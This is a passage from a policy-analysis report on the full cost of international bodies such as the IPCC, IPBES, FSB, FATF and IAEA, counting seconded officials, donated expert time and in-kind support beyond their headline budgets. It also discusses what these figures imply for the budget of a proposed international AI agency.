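# The full cost of international bodies that rely on seconded staff and national in-kind work

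## How these bodies are staffed and paid for

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for governments, runs on a trust fund supported by voluntary contributions from member governments. In Lima in October 2025, its secretariat presented a revised budget of CHF 10.4 million for 2025 and a proposed budget of CHF 12.1 million for 2026, according to the draft report of the session (IPCC, 2026). Two months earlier, the IPCC had appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries to write its Seventh Assessment Report, which takes several years. The fund pays them no salary and is too small to do so. Split evenly, the whole 2026 budget would give each author about CHF 18,200 and leave nothing for the secretariat or meetings.

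Most of the IPCC's resources support participants from developing countries and economies in transition, according to its paper on fundraising (IPCC, 2026). The secretariat's budget paper for the Lima meeting allows CHF 4,000 per journey plus 17 per cent for meeting costs (IPCC, 2025), so each funded person costs the fund CHF 4,680 per meeting. When authors from all three IPCC working groups first met together, in Paris in December 2025, the secretariat supported the travel of 251 of the 700 attendees, according to a progress report (IPCC, 2026). At the standard rate, that is about CHF 1.2 million, assuming the meeting used its full allowance. Universities, research institutes and government agencies paid the authors for that week and for the months of writing before and after it.

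Several other international bodies work this way. A *network body* has a small secretariat and relies on national agencies or experts to do its main work. An *inspectorate* employs its own staff to check whether states or firms comply with rules. The *headline budget* of either is the money that passes through its own approved budget in a year. That money pays for much of an inspectorate's checking, but it may pay for little of a network body's work beyond coordination.

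### What the bodies do

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how societies adapt, and ways to limit it. Governments then approve the summaries. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does similar work on biodiversity. Volunteer experts review the literature on species, ecosystems and what people get from them, and member governments approve the result.

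The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. The G20 governments set it up in April 2009, after the financial crisis. It monitors the global financial system for weaknesses, develops policy recommendations and reviews whether members have carried them out, but its decisions are not binding. It has 70 member institutions from 25 jurisdictions and 10 international organisations, according to its latest accounts, published in September (FSB, 2026).

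The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them. It also reviews how well countries apply the standards, in what it calls mutual evaluations, and publishes a list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. According to FATF's *Annual Report 2023-2024*, members provide the experts for these evaluations, and would-be members must commit to making assessors available. FATF's function is close to an inspector's, but this report counts it as a network body because most of the people who carry out that function are on national payrolls.

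The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has 180 member states, is the inspectorate in this group. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites and account for nuclear material to check that states are not diverting it to weapons. This verification work takes less than two fifths of the agency's operational regular budget. The agency also promotes nuclear power, sets safety standards and helps poorer countries use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming.

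### What the headline budgets commonly omit

A *seconded official* is someone whom a national employer lends to an international body. The employer may keep paying the official's salary. In 2023–24, 8 of the 68 people in FATF's secretariat were on secondment or loan from member jurisdictions. The published budget has a single line for staff costs, so it does not show who paid those eight. Similarly, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme provide the two senior posts in the IPCC's secretariat.

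*Donated expert time* is work by experts whom the body does not pay, usually during or on top of a salaried job. IPCC authors, for example, volunteer "hundreds of hours", according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Reviewers also donate their time. More than 4,500 experts registered to comment on the first draft of one IPCC special report, on climate change and cities, and the review drew over 30,000 comments in eight weeks, by the IPCC secretariat's count.

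In a *nationally run assessment*, national authorities carry out and pay for a review, test or inspection under international rules. In June 2026 the FATF plenary adopted evaluations of Canada and Türkiye (FATF, 2026). For each such report, officials from other governments serve as assessors, and officials in the country under review assemble the evidence and answer questions. FATF's own budget covers the secretariat's part, which in 2023–24 included 74 missions in support of peer evaluations.

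Buildings and services are also missing from the accounts. An *in-kind contribution* is staff, services, premises or equipment supplied directly instead of cash. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution that serves central banks, houses the FSB and provides its accounting, human resources and IT free of charge, and the FSB's accounts put no value on any of it. At the IPCC, each group of authors relies on a *technical support unit*, an office that a host government usually funds. The IPCC budget paper acknowledges twelve governments for supporting these units, and others for hosting meetings or helping to run its data centre.

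### Budgets and staff numbers

The most recent figures are below. The FATF figures come from *GAFI Reporte anual 2024-2025* (Gómez Muñoz, 2026), a summary of FATF's annual report for Mexico's institute of public accountants. FATF's total is the sum of the six budget lines in that summary. The IAEA's budget comes from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025).

| Body | Type | Headline budget | Secretariat staff | Source |
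|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Network body | CHF 12.1 million (2026, as presented for approval) | 17 (March 2026) | IPCC for the budget, IPCC for staff |
| FSB | Network body | CHF 15.2 million (year to March 2026, from accounts) | 38 (average over the year) | FSB |
| FATF | Network body | EUR 15.4 million (financial year 2025) | 86 (2024–25) | Gómez Muñoz |
| IAEA | Inspectorate, in part | EUR 442.1 million (2026, regular budget) | Over 2,000 (order of magnitude only) | IAEA, for the budget |

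These rows don't all measure the same thing. The IPCC figure is a ceiling on spending. The Panel approved the 2026 budget in Lima after its finance task team had met five times to discuss the numbers, so the final total may differ a little from the CHF 12.1 million that the secretariat first presented. But approving a budget doesn't raise the money for it, and the IPCC usually spends less than it budgets. In 2025 it spent CHF 6.9 million against a revised budget of CHF 10.4 million, and received only CHF 3.8 million in contributions. The IPCC fundraising paper projects spending of CHF 8.8 million for 2026 if work goes ahead as normal. Inside Climate News gives an annual operating budget of about $9 million, which is closer to what the IPCC spends than to what the Panel approves.

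Even the lower figure depends on reserves. IPCC Deputy Secretary Ermira Fida warned that governments had paid in just 19 per cent of the approved 2026 budget by June 2026, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. Talks on the 2027 budget in Addis Ababa in October 2026 ended in stalemate, and countries reached agreement only at a resumed online session in early December, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) explains that they agreed a partial budget. The year 2026 is therefore better for comparison.

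The FSB holds no assets and earns no revenue. The BIS employs nearly all of its staff and pays nearly all of its bills, and the FSB's accounts add up what the BIS and other organisations spent on its behalf. In the year to March 2025, the FSB had an average of 40 staff and this spending totalled CHF 15.6 million, up from CHF 13.0 million in its previous accounts (FSB, 2025). Unlike the other bodies' headline figures, the total already counts some seconded officials, because it includes CHF 279,000 for staff from the International Monetary Fund and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority.

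Dividing the latest FSB total by 38 staff gives about CHF 400,000 a head. This is a poor guide to what a similar official would cost elsewhere, because the total includes travel, other running costs and CHF 1.6 million in reimbursements to staff who owe US income tax. Those reimbursements were more than three times the previous year's amount, although a CHF 0.7 million fall in a related pension liability partly offset them.

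FATF's staff count also needs careful interpretation. The secretariat grew from 68 people to 86 between one annual report and the next, a rise of 26 per cent, while the budget rose by about 8 per cent, from EUR 14.3 million. The apparent cost per head therefore fell from about EUR 211,000 to EUR 180,000, but this is not reliable evidence of a gain in efficiency. The new staff may have arrived late in the year, more of them may have come on loan, or the two counts may not cover quite the same people.

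The IAEA's regular budget is the most settled of the four figures. Member states held it at the 2025 level in cash terms, and in May 2026 the G-77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, referred to the 2026–27 programme as approved. The agency also has voluntary contributions to spend, in addition to the regular budget.

### Budgets as yardsticks

People who propose an international AI agency use such budgets to estimate what it would cost. They take the IPCC as the model for a body that would assess the science, or the IAEA as the model for one that would inspect, and base their estimate on that body's budget. But CHF 12.1 million a year for an IPCC-style body on AI would cover a secretariat of about 17, plus travel, meetings and some editing. It would not pay for the authors or the offices that support them. Unless employers release several hundred experts at their own expense,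 as they do for climate science, the new body would need a much larger budget than the IPCC's.

Comparing a network body with an inspectorate is even riskier. The IAEA's regular budget is nearly 29 times FATF's. Some of that gap must reflect a real difference in cost, since nuclear inspectors need laboratories, instruments and a great deal of travel, and the IAEA does much besides inspecting. But some of it exists only because national governments pay the salaries of FATF's assessors, and the two headline budgets don't show how much.

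Under the heading "Value for money", FATF's 2023–24 annual report charts its budget of about $15 million beside those of INTERPOL, the OECD and two UN offices, which range from $122 million to $499 million. The FATF figure excludes the time members' experts spend on evaluations.

A headline budget can also change while the work stays the same. For years the WMO gave the IPCC administrative support as an in-kind contribution. In the 2026 budget, the trust fund takes over part of that cost, which adds CHF 300,000 to the secretariat's budget line for services the IPCC was already receiving.

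## Which costs belong to the body

The IPCC secretariat proposed charging CHF 300,000 in WMO services to the IPCC's trust fund, but the Panel did not accept the proposal in Lima. The draft budget for 2026 tripled the line for WMO administrative support, from CHF 150,000 to CHF 450,000, to cover services that the WMO had been giving in kind, according to the IPCC budget paper. Member countries asked for the reasons. The Panel then noted the trust fund's worsening finances and postponed the decision to its 65th session, according to the IPCC session report. It approved a 2026 budget of CHF 10.8 million, compared with CHF 12.1 million in the draft. The WMO item accounts for CHF 300,000 of the difference, and most of the rest was cut from a heading that covers editing, publications and communications.

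If the Panel had agreed, the headline budget would have risen by almost 3 per cent and the secretariat's own line by more than 10 per cent, while the WMO kept providing the same services. The total of all resources behind the IPCC would have stayed the same, as long as the CHF 300,000 added to the budget was also subtracted from the in-kind side.

The figure is easy to misread because the trust fund already pays the WMO CHF 300,000 a year: CHF 150,000 for administration, CHF 100,000 for IT and CHF 50,000 for utilities. The proposal would have doubled this charge, which appears to be the allocation that stays "unchanged at CHF 300,000 per year" in the IPCC fundraising paper's projections.

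Accounts have also dropped contributions they once included. Until 2013, the IPCC's table of contributions included Japan's payments for the technical support unit that works on national greenhouse gas inventories. Since 2014, the accounts have treated that money as passing through and left it out. According to figures in the IPCC budget paper, total recorded contributions fell from CHF 7.1 million to CHF 4.4 million in one year, and nearly half of the drop was Japanese money that was still paid but no longer counted.

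### Four meanings of "true cost"

UNEP lends the IPBES secretariat a programme officer at P-4, a mid-career UN grade. IPBES's *Financial and budgetary arrangements for the Platform* (2021) puts the value of this secondment at US$180,600 a year. The "true cost" of the arrangement could mean any of four numbers.

The *cash spent by the body* on the officer's salary is zero, because UNEP pays it. The *cash spent by all parties* is $180,600.

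The *opportunity cost* is the value of what the officer would otherwise have produced at UNEP. UNEP presumably expects a P-4 officer to do work worth at least the salary, so $180,600 is a reasonable first guess. It could be badly wrong if the officer was the only person who could run a programme, or if little work remained in the old job.

The *incremental cost* is spending that would not have occurred if IPBES did not exist. If UNEP would have employed the officer anyway and left the old job unfilled, the incremental cost is zero. If UNEP hired someone more junior to cover the old duties, the cost might be $121,000, IPBES's standard annual figure for a post at the lower P-2 grade. If UNEP created the post for IPBES and would otherwise have kept the money, the cost is the full $180,600.

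These numbers suit different decisions. Governments thinking of closing IPBES would want the incremental cost, since that is roughly what they would save. A university whose best ecologist is busy with an IPBES chapter has reason to care about opportunity cost. People planning a new body need to know how much work it takes to run one, whoever pays, so spending by all parties is a better starting point for them. If members may refuse to lend staff, the planners also need the *replacement cost*, which is what the body would pay to buy the same work itself. For the UNEP officer, replacement cost is probably close to spending by all parties, because IPBES would also hire at UN rates.

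Spending by all parties leaves out unpaid work, such as a chapter that an expert drafts on a Sunday. To include that work, someone has to put a price on the hours, usually based on a salary figure from another source. Any total that includes donated time is therefore partly an estimate, even if its other figures look exact.

### Layers and a ratio

Some resources are much more closely tied to a body than others. The closest is its headline budget, followed by the in-kind support that it lists and values, such as lent staff, offices and meeting rooms. Donated expert time is less closely tied, because the body depends on it but rarely records it. National assessment work that authorities pay for themselves is further removed. The most distant is activity that the body merely prompts, such as research that a funder commissions because of a gap identified in one of the body's reports.

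The *full-to-headline ratio* is the total of all resources counted within a stated boundary, divided by the headline budget:

*R = (H + K + D + N) / H*

Here *H* is the headline budget, *K* the listed in-kind support, *D* the donated expert time and *N* the national assessment work, all for the same period and in the same currency. A ratio of 1 means the budget covers everything inside the boundary. At a ratio of 2, others supply a dollar's worth of work for every dollar in the budget. The formula leaves out prompted activity, and the IPBES figures show why it should.

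### The IPBES ledger for 2019–20

IPBES is a good test case because its secretariat has published a figure for almost every layer of cost. The table gives the IPBES paper's figures for the two years together.

| Layer | What it contains | 2019–20, US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Headline budget | Cash received by the trust fund | 11.1 |
| Listed in-kind support | Staff, offices, venues and local support that donors provided directly | 3.4 |
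| Donated expert time | Unpaid work by authors, task force members and the two governing panels | 5.4–10.7 |
| National assessment work | None: IPBES does not review countries | 0 |
| Prompted activity | Research calls and training that IPBES says it "catalysed" | 59.5 |

About three fifths of the listed in-kind support went to technical support units, which IPBES uses much as the IPCC does. Norway's contribution to the capacity-building unit was the largest, at $300,000 in each year. About another quarter covered the salaries of two secretariat staff, the UNEP officer and a head of fundraising whom the French foreign ministry pays. The range for donated time comes from assuming that each expert gives 10 to 20 per cent of a working year, valued at an average academic salary.

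The resources inside the boundary come to between $19.9 million and $25.2 million, which is 1.8 to 2.3 times the headline figure of cash received. If prompted activity is also counted, the ratio rises to between 7.1 and 7.6.

The cash figure for IPBES should be what it spent rather than what it received, because the other layers in the ledger measure resources used during the two years. IPBES received $11.1 million over that period and spent $8.2 million. Part of the gap arose because the pandemic moved most of the 2020 meetings online. Other meetings were postponed to a later year, and several support units started work only in late 2019.

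The table below shows all the versions because the choice between them matters. Its third row uses the budgets that the IPBES Plenary approved, which were far higher than either receipts or spending.

| What counts as the headline | Two-year total, US$ million | Ratio | Ratio with prompted activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash received | 11.1 | 1.8–2.3 | 7.1–7.6 |
| Cash spent | 8.2 | 2.1–2.7 | 9.3–10.0 |
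| Approved budgets | 15.4 | 1.6–1.9 | 5.4–5.8 |

The row for cash spent is the one to use, because approved budgets are too high and can lead to double counting. For instance, Basque hosts gave IPBES meeting rooms worth $61,000 for an authors' meeting in 2019. If the approved budget already included money for a venue, adding the gift to that budget counts the same rooms twice. IPBES names free venues as one reason it spent less than planned in 2018, and reports similar savings in 2019.

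Spending is also an imperfect denominator, because it falls when a gift replaces a purchase. Each free venue therefore raises the ratio slightly, even though the meeting uses the same resources. The transfer in the WMO proposal would have lowered the IPCC's ratio. If we assume for illustration that the full resources behind the IPCC were twice its approved 2026 budget, the ratio would have fallen from 2.00 to 1.95.

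The IPCC trust fund spent far more than it received in 2025, whereas IPBES received more than it spent in 2019–20. Dividing by receipts therefore makes the ratio too low for IPBES and would make it too high for the IPCC. An analyst who compared the two ratios could find a difference that came entirely from changes in the two bodies' cash balances.

The result also depends on the years chosen. Splitting the donated time between the two years in proportion to the number of experts (533 in 2019 and 498 in 2020) gives a ratio of 1.9 to 2.5 for 2019 and 2.3 to 3.1 for 2020. The ratio rose because travel and meeting costs collapsed in the pandemic year while the estimate of donated time, which is based on a count of people, hardly changed. IPBES did not become more dependent on volunteers. Both years were also quiet compared with 2016, when several large assessments were under way and 1,172 experts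 took part. IPBES estimates that the time donated since 2014 has been worth between $29.4 million and $57.7 million, against $41 million in cash received. That is 0.7 to 1.4 times the cash, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 times in 2019–20.

Another reason the 2.1 to 2.7 is probably low is that the estimate leaves out some contributions. IPBES gives no value for seven volunteer interns who each worked full time for three to six months. At the average academic salary that IPBES uses for its experts, $52,000 a year, they would add between $91,000 and $182,000, which is too little to matter. Outside reviewers may matter more. The estimate covers people who sit on assessments, task forces and the governing panels, but does not mention those who comment on drafts. A recent IPBES report on business and biodiversity drew over 6,000 comments, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the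 IPBES Plenary and Stakeholder Day* (2026).

### Why prompted activity stays out

Four research calls account for $56.2 million of the $59.5 million. In these calls, the European Union and BiodivERsA, a network of research funders, invited scientists to propose projects on topics such as the decline of wild pollinators, in some cases to fill gaps that an IPBES assessment had identified.

IPBES may well have influenced what this money bought, but the EU would probably have spent at least some of it on biodiversity research anyway. Most of the sum is therefore unlikely to be an incremental cost of IPBES. The research also didn't go into the reports that IPBES was producing in 2019–20, because the calls had only just gone out. The $59.5 million isn't a complete total of the activity IPBES prompted, since IPBES offers these calls and training projects as examples known to its secretariat.

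A simpler objection is that this money is a result of the work. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in February 2026 the IPBES Plenary adopted indicators for judging its workplans, including the number of projects or amount of funds "catalyzed" to fill gaps in knowledge. Counting the same money as a cost would make IPBES look more expensive each time it persuaded a funder to act.

The remaining $3.3 million of prompted activity is harder to classify. It paid for training and for support to countries, including $0.8 million from Germany to help eleven countries carry out national ecosystem assessments and set up national platforms for IPBES. Building capacity is one of IPBES's official functions, so there is a case for including this money, which would raise the ratio on spending to between 2.5 and 3.1. The argument for leaving it out is that the national assessments serve the countries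 that carry them out, and IPBES could produce its global reports without them.

### Hard cases

The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC), which coordinates ocean science within UNESCO, has a written test for such cases. It asked members to declare what they had given in kind during 2022. Under the rules in *Reporting on in-kind contributions*, a contribution counts only if the IOC needed it to meet its objectives and would otherwise have paid for it from its own budget. National spending that benefits people in the same country is in principle excluded, even when it is part of an IOC programme. Cash gifts go in a separate account. A contribution is valued at what the contributor spent, provided the whole contribution was for the IOC.

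The UNEP officer and the technical support units pass this test. The EU's research calls do not, because IPBES could not have paid $56.2 million for them from a fund that spent $8.2 million in two years.

Donated expert time may also fail the IOC's rule. Paying for it would have raised IPBES's spending over the two years by between 66 and 130 per cent, and the $2.9 million left over from those years' receipts would not have covered even the low estimate. If the experts had asked for wages, IPBES would more likely have written fewer reports than paid them. Read strictly, the rule would therefore exclude IPBES's largest resource after cash. That may be sensible for accounts, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the work takes. The first half of the rule is enough for measuring the size of a body. Under it, work counts if the body needs it to do its job, whether or not the body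 could have afforded to buy it.

The cost of an international body should exclude work that a state would do anyway. Central banks watch for trouble in their own financial systems whether or not the Financial Stability Board (FSB) exists. When one of them passes its analysis on to the FSB, only the extra work counts as a cost of the FSB, such as reworking the figures into a common format and attending the meetings. To identify the extra work, an estimator can ask which tasks the agency would drop if the international body closed. The staff who do the work will often have to guess, and they may have reason to exaggerate, so it is safer to give a low figure that excludes the doubtful hours and a high figure that includes them.

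Government delegations raise the same difficulty. Over 1,680 people registered to attend the 2026 IPBES Plenary in Manchester in person. IPBES can't approve a report without its member governments, and their delegates' time is valuable. But delegates represent their own countries, and inspectorates also need them. The IAEA's budget, for example, does not include the salaries of the diplomats who vote on it in Vienna. Leaving delegations out on both sides keeps the comparison fair, although it understates the cost of both.

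Some work serves both the state and the international body. A Dutch government agency that models ecosystems for IPBES, for example, may use the same models at home. The IOC largely avoids having to split such costs by valuing only contributions that are wholly for its own purposes. Where that rule is too strict, hours worked are the best basis for a split, if anyone has recorded them. Two international bodies can also share a cost. In 2020 Norway gave $39,325 for a joint IPCC and IPBES workshop on climate and biodiversity. Either body could reasonably include the full sum in its own ledger, but a combined total should count it only once.

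*Compliance costs.* When a country passes a new law to meet FATF's standards, or a bank hires staff to check its customers, the spending follows from FATF's rules but does not help to run FATF. It belongs outside the boundary for much the same reason as the research calls do. If it were included, FATF would appear more expensive the stricter and more effective its rules were. Collecting evidence for a FATF evaluation belongs inside the boundary, as national assessment work, because the evaluation can't go ahead without it. The same officials may work on both compliance and evidence collection in the same week.

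Some donors earmark their cash gifts to IPBES for a particular purpose, and these gifts are easy to count twice. One table in the IPBES paper lists all of them, a total of $1.03 million over the two years. Of that, $684,000 was for activities in the approved budget and is already included in the $11.1 million received, so adding it again would inflate the cash figure by 6 per cent.

The other third, $343,000, is a true addition. It was for activities outside the approved budget, and most of it was a French contribution of $265,000 to the cost of hosting the 2019 Plenary in Paris. Money or support that donors give to a body outside its regular budget is called an *extrabudgetary contribution*. The hosting money must be separate from the main receipts, because France's entire entry there for 2019 is $416,000, which is less than the hosting money plus the $263,000 that France earmarked for assessments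 that year. If IPBES spent the whole $343,000 within the two years, including it raises the upper end of the ratio from 2.7 to 2.8 and leaves the lower end at 2.1.

In a larger case, the IPCC's revised 2025 budget includes CHF 904,508 for the Malaysian part of the technical support unit for Working Group III, which assesses ways to limit climate change. Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States earmarked contributions for it through the trust fund. The IPCC also lists Malaysia among its in-kind contributors, as a host of the same unit. Someone who estimated the unit's full running cost and added it to the headline budget as in-kind support would count up to CHF 904,508 twice, nearly 9 per cent of that year's budget. The approved 2026 budget has no such line, so donors' choices about how to send their money affect any comparison between the two years.

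Adding up costs across several organisations risks counting some of them twice. The UNEP officer's salary appears both in UNEP's accounts and on IPBES's list of in-kind support. Both entries are correct, but a total for UN environmental work that added UNEP's budget to the full cost of IPBES would count that salary twice.

The IPCC's published list of in-kind contributions does not contain enough information to build a ledger like the IPBES one. As of October 2025 the list had 32 entries, ranging from the office of the IPCC Chair, which the United Kingdom hosts, to a junior officer on loan from China. Each entry names the donor and the type of support, but none gives a monetary value. The WMO's request for CHF 300,000 is a rare example of a price for part of one entry.

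## Seconded officials and nationally paid support staff

A government that lends an official to an international body can ask the body to repay the whole salary, ask it to repay part, or pay everything itself. The official does the same work in each case, but the body's headline budget changes. The table uses the UNEP officer at IPBES, whose post is priced at $180,600 a year. UNEP actually pays everything. The other two rows are hypothetical, and the middle one assumes that IPBES pays $40,000 of the total as allowances.

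| Arrangement | Net cost to the sender | In the receiver's budget | In-kind support to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver reimburses everything | $0 | $180,600 | $0 |
| Receiver pays allowances | $140,600 | $40,000 | $140,600 |
| Sender pays everything | $180,600 | $0 | $180,600 |

The last two columns add up to $180,600 in every row. If the budget already contains the $40,000, adding the full $180,600 as in-kind support counts that $40,000 twice. To prevent this, *In-Kind and In-Service Awards* (Tariga, 2015), a finance procedure for the World Health Organization (WHO), instructs staff to record any cash top-up separately and subtract it from the value of the secondee.

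The cost of a seconded official is hard to find in the sending organisation's accounts because the salary is included in the ordinary payroll with those of other staff. If the international body reimburses the salary, and the sender records the salary as spending and the refund as income, both organisations report the same salary as an expense. One of the two entries then has to be removed from any combined total.

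The FSB's staffing blurs these categories. Most of its secretariat comes from member authorities, but they sign contracts with the BIS, which pays them on its own scale. The accounts treat them as BIS staff. A few others keep their contracts with their home employer. In the year to March 2025, the International Monetary Fund, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, lent an average of 2.5 people. The FSB put their cost at CHF 624,000 and included it in both contributions and expenses, so adding it again would double-count it. The accounts give no value for the services of the FSB's unpaid Chair, named in that year's report as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England.

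FATF includes lent staff in its headcount, which distorts any figure for cost per head. If FATF paid nothing for its eight staff on secondment or loan in 2023–24, its budget per paid person was about EUR 239,000, compared with EUR 211,000 when all 68 staff are counted. At the higher average, the eight would have been worth EUR 1.9 million, or 13 per cent of the budget. This estimate is probably too high, since the average includes travel and other running costs, and FATF may have reimbursed some of the bodies that lent the staff.

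### What the accounting rules allow

Many international organisations follow the International Public Sector Accounting Standards (IPSAS). IPSAS 23 allows but does not require a body to record donated services as revenue, with a matching expense. IPSAS 47, which replaces it for financial years starting in 2026 or later, also makes this optional.

Organisations have used this freedom in very different ways. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, asked other organisations how they handle in-kind support and published the answers in *In-Kind Contributions* (2023).

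| Organisation | Where donated staff or services appear | How it values them |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Revenue and expense | Standard cost of an equivalent post, or a comparable figure from the donor |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | Revenue | Extra cost of hiring equivalent international staff |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Notes to the accounts | Standard cost for the grade and location |
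| International Organization for Migration (IOM) | Notes to the accounts, for major services only | Quantity of service, with no monetary value |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Outside the accounts, with some details in reports to a committee | None, because it finds valuation too difficult |

The UN refugee agency records donated experts as revenue if they join an emergency deployment for at least three months, but it leaves out many other donated services.

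The choice can change a body's apparent size. In-kind support made up 23 per cent of the OSCE's recognised revenue in 2019. If the OSCE had followed the IMO's practice, it could have reported up to 23 per cent less revenue with the same staff. This figure is a maximum because some of the support may have been goods. The effect would have been small at WHO, where in-kind contributions were about $80 million in 2020, or 2 per cent of revenue, even though the pandemic brought in many donations.

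Suppose two bodies each spend $10 million in cash and host ten unpaid secondees valued at $180,600 each. The first includes the secondees in its accounts and reports costs of $11.8 million, while the second leaves them out and reports $10 million. An analyst who adds $1.8 million to both figures will get the second body's total right but count the first body's secondees twice.

A body may record donated staff in its accounts but leave them out of its budget. Since 2014–15, WHO has kept in-kind and in-service contributions outside its programme budget, according to Tariga. A lent epidemiologist therefore raises the revenue and spending in WHO's accounts without raising the budget that member states approve. Under the 2015 procedure, WHO records a contribution worth less than $50,000 only if the donor agreement requires it. At IPBES's rate, three months of an officer's time would cost $45,150.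 If ten governments each lent WHO one such officer for three months, it could receive $451,500 of labour without having to record any of it.

American non-profits have less choice. Under the US standard ASC 958-605, they must record donated services that create or improve a non-financial asset, such as a building. They must also record donated work that needs specialised skills, comes from people who have those skills, and would typically have to be bought if nobody donated it. UNEP's officer would probably qualify, since IPBES would otherwise have to hire a programme officer. A body set up as an American non-profit would then have to record the $180,600, which a body using IPSAS could leave out.

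A full-cost estimate built from the cash budget and a separate list of lent staff is safer than one based on the total in the financial statements. The notes to the statements are often the best place to find that list.

### The price of one secondee

An official's salary is only part of what the employer pays. IPBES publishes no breakdown of its $180,600, but the FSB's accounts give one for its own staff. In the year to March 2025, basic salary and allowances made up 73 per cent of the FSB's staff costs, pension contributions 20 per cent, and insurance and other personnel costs the rest. The first row below applies those shares to the UNEP officer.

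| Measure | Amount per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and allowances | About $133,000 | UNEP's costs divide up as the FSB's do |
| Full employment cost | $180,600 | IPBES's price covers pension and insurance |
| Replacement cost | About $195,000 | IPBES hires at the same grade and pays an 8 per cent administrative charge |

The replacement figure excludes recruitment costs and any weeks when the post would be vacant. The 8 per cent charge is an assumption, though UN trust funds commonly carry a charge of this kind.

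A ledger of what a body uses now should record the full employment cost, because salary alone would leave out more than a quarter of it. If only a national pay scale is available, multiplying the salary by about 1.4 gives a rough full cost, again based on the FSB's proportions. The multiplier would need to be higher for governments with generous pensions.

IPBES reported the same value, $180,600, for both 2019 and 2020, which suggests a standard rate rather than the officer's actual pay. Standard rates are convenient and keep individual salaries private, but they hide differences between senders. Under its procedure, WHO records the average cost of the post unless the donor agreement names another figure, so two people who do the same job at WHO can have different values in its accounts.

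Replacement cost matters most when the receiving body pays more than the sender. The FSB's secondees cost about CHF 250,000 each in the year to March 2025. Assuming the BIS paid all the FSB's travel and other administrative expenses, it spent about CHF 367,000 on each BIS employee at the FSB. Excluding items related to US tax and counting the 1.3 graduates who also worked there lowers that to CHF 334,000. On these figures, a BIS employee would cost between a third and a half more than the secondee they replaced.

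Some of the gap may arise because the secondees held more junior posts. The FSB also estimates a secondee's cost from the average for similar professionals when it lacks the actual figure. The difference hardly matters for the FSB, because hiring 2.5 BIS employees instead of using secondees would have added between 1 and 2 per cent to its total. It would matter far more for a body that borrowed half its staff.

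### What the sender gets back

Organisations that second staff also benefit from the arrangement. An official who spends two years in an international secretariat comes home with knowledge and contacts that the employer might otherwise have paid for. The official may also help draft rules that the home government will have to follow. The sender might therefore subtract the value of these benefits from the cost of the secondment. If UNEP valued them at a quarter of what it spends, the net cost of its officer would fall to about $135,000.

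It makes sense for UNEP to deduct the benefits of lending staff from the cost, because an employer deciding whether to lend someone should weigh what it gains against what it gives up. A finance ministry may likewise be right to see a place at the FSB as cheap training.

Deducting the lender's benefits from the cost of a secondment makes less sense when measuring what a body needs. IPBES has one full-time officer on loan from UNEP, whether UNEP gains a lot from the loan or nothing. Regular employees also take skills and contacts to their next jobs, and nobody deducts those from an inspectorate's wage bill, so deducting them for a network body would make it look cheaper for no good reason. Influence is even harder to treat as a saving, because one government's greater say over a text may reduce another's.

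The full cost should therefore stay in the full-to-headline ratio. The sender's benefits are more useful as evidence of how willing institutions will be to offer staff. Central banks have good reason to keep staff close to a body that shapes the rules for their banks. A new body with little influence could not count on the same offers, so its founders should budget for replacement cost.

### Technical support units

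The IPCC relies on seconded and nationally paid staff far more than one would guess from its secretariat's headcount. Each working group is led by two co-chairs, who are supported by a technical support unit. The unit's staff run meetings, edit drafts, and produce graphics and websites. A longtime contributor called these units the "core machinery" of a working group, according to Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*.

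Helping to select authors for the next assessment was typical of the Working Group III unit's work. Nominations closed on 17 April 2025. By 21 April the unit had compiled all 1,211, produced statistics on the candidates and mapped their expertise by keyword, according to the October edition of the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025). The working group's elected scientists could then rank the candidates and choose 222.

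IPBES gives a dollar value for each donor's contribution to its support units. In 2019 the contributions ranged from $2,000, listed jointly for BiodivERsA and a French biodiversity research foundation, to $300,000 from Norway. The IPCC names its donors but does not give values, so contributions to its units have to be roughly estimated.

The IPCC leaves Japan's funding for the unit on greenhouse gas inventories out of its main table of contributions, but records the amounts in a note. Japan paid CHF 990,930 for the unit in 2024, about four times the CHF 243,000 that the table lists as its contribution that year. Between 2014 and 2024, it paid CHF 13.3 million for the unit.

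The IPCC has four main units, one for each working group and one for inventories. If each cost as much as Japan paid for one in 2024, together they would cost about CHF 4 million a year, equal to 37 per cent of the approved 2026 budget. The estimate is crude because the units differ in size and some of their funding already passes through the trust fund. The working-group units may also cost more when their authors are busy.

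The two senior IPCC secretariat posts that WMO and UNEP provide also lack a published value. IPBES valued the post of its head of fundraising, which France pays for, at $279,800 a year. At that rate, the two IPCC posts would cost about $560,000, or CHF 450,000 to CHF 500,000 at 0.8 to 0.9 francs to the dollar. This would add 4 to 5 per cent to the approved 2026 budget. The estimate is more likely too low than too high, because it uses 2019–20 prices and the secretariat's most senior jobs may pay more.

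### The loss of US support

In January 2025 the Working Group III unit had five staff in Washington, at the federal programme that coordinates US research on global change. It could also call on technical staff in Asheville, North Carolina, and had a small office at a university in Kuala Lumpur (IPCC, *Progress Reports*, January 2025). The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, counted nine Americans among the unit's ten staff in *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*.

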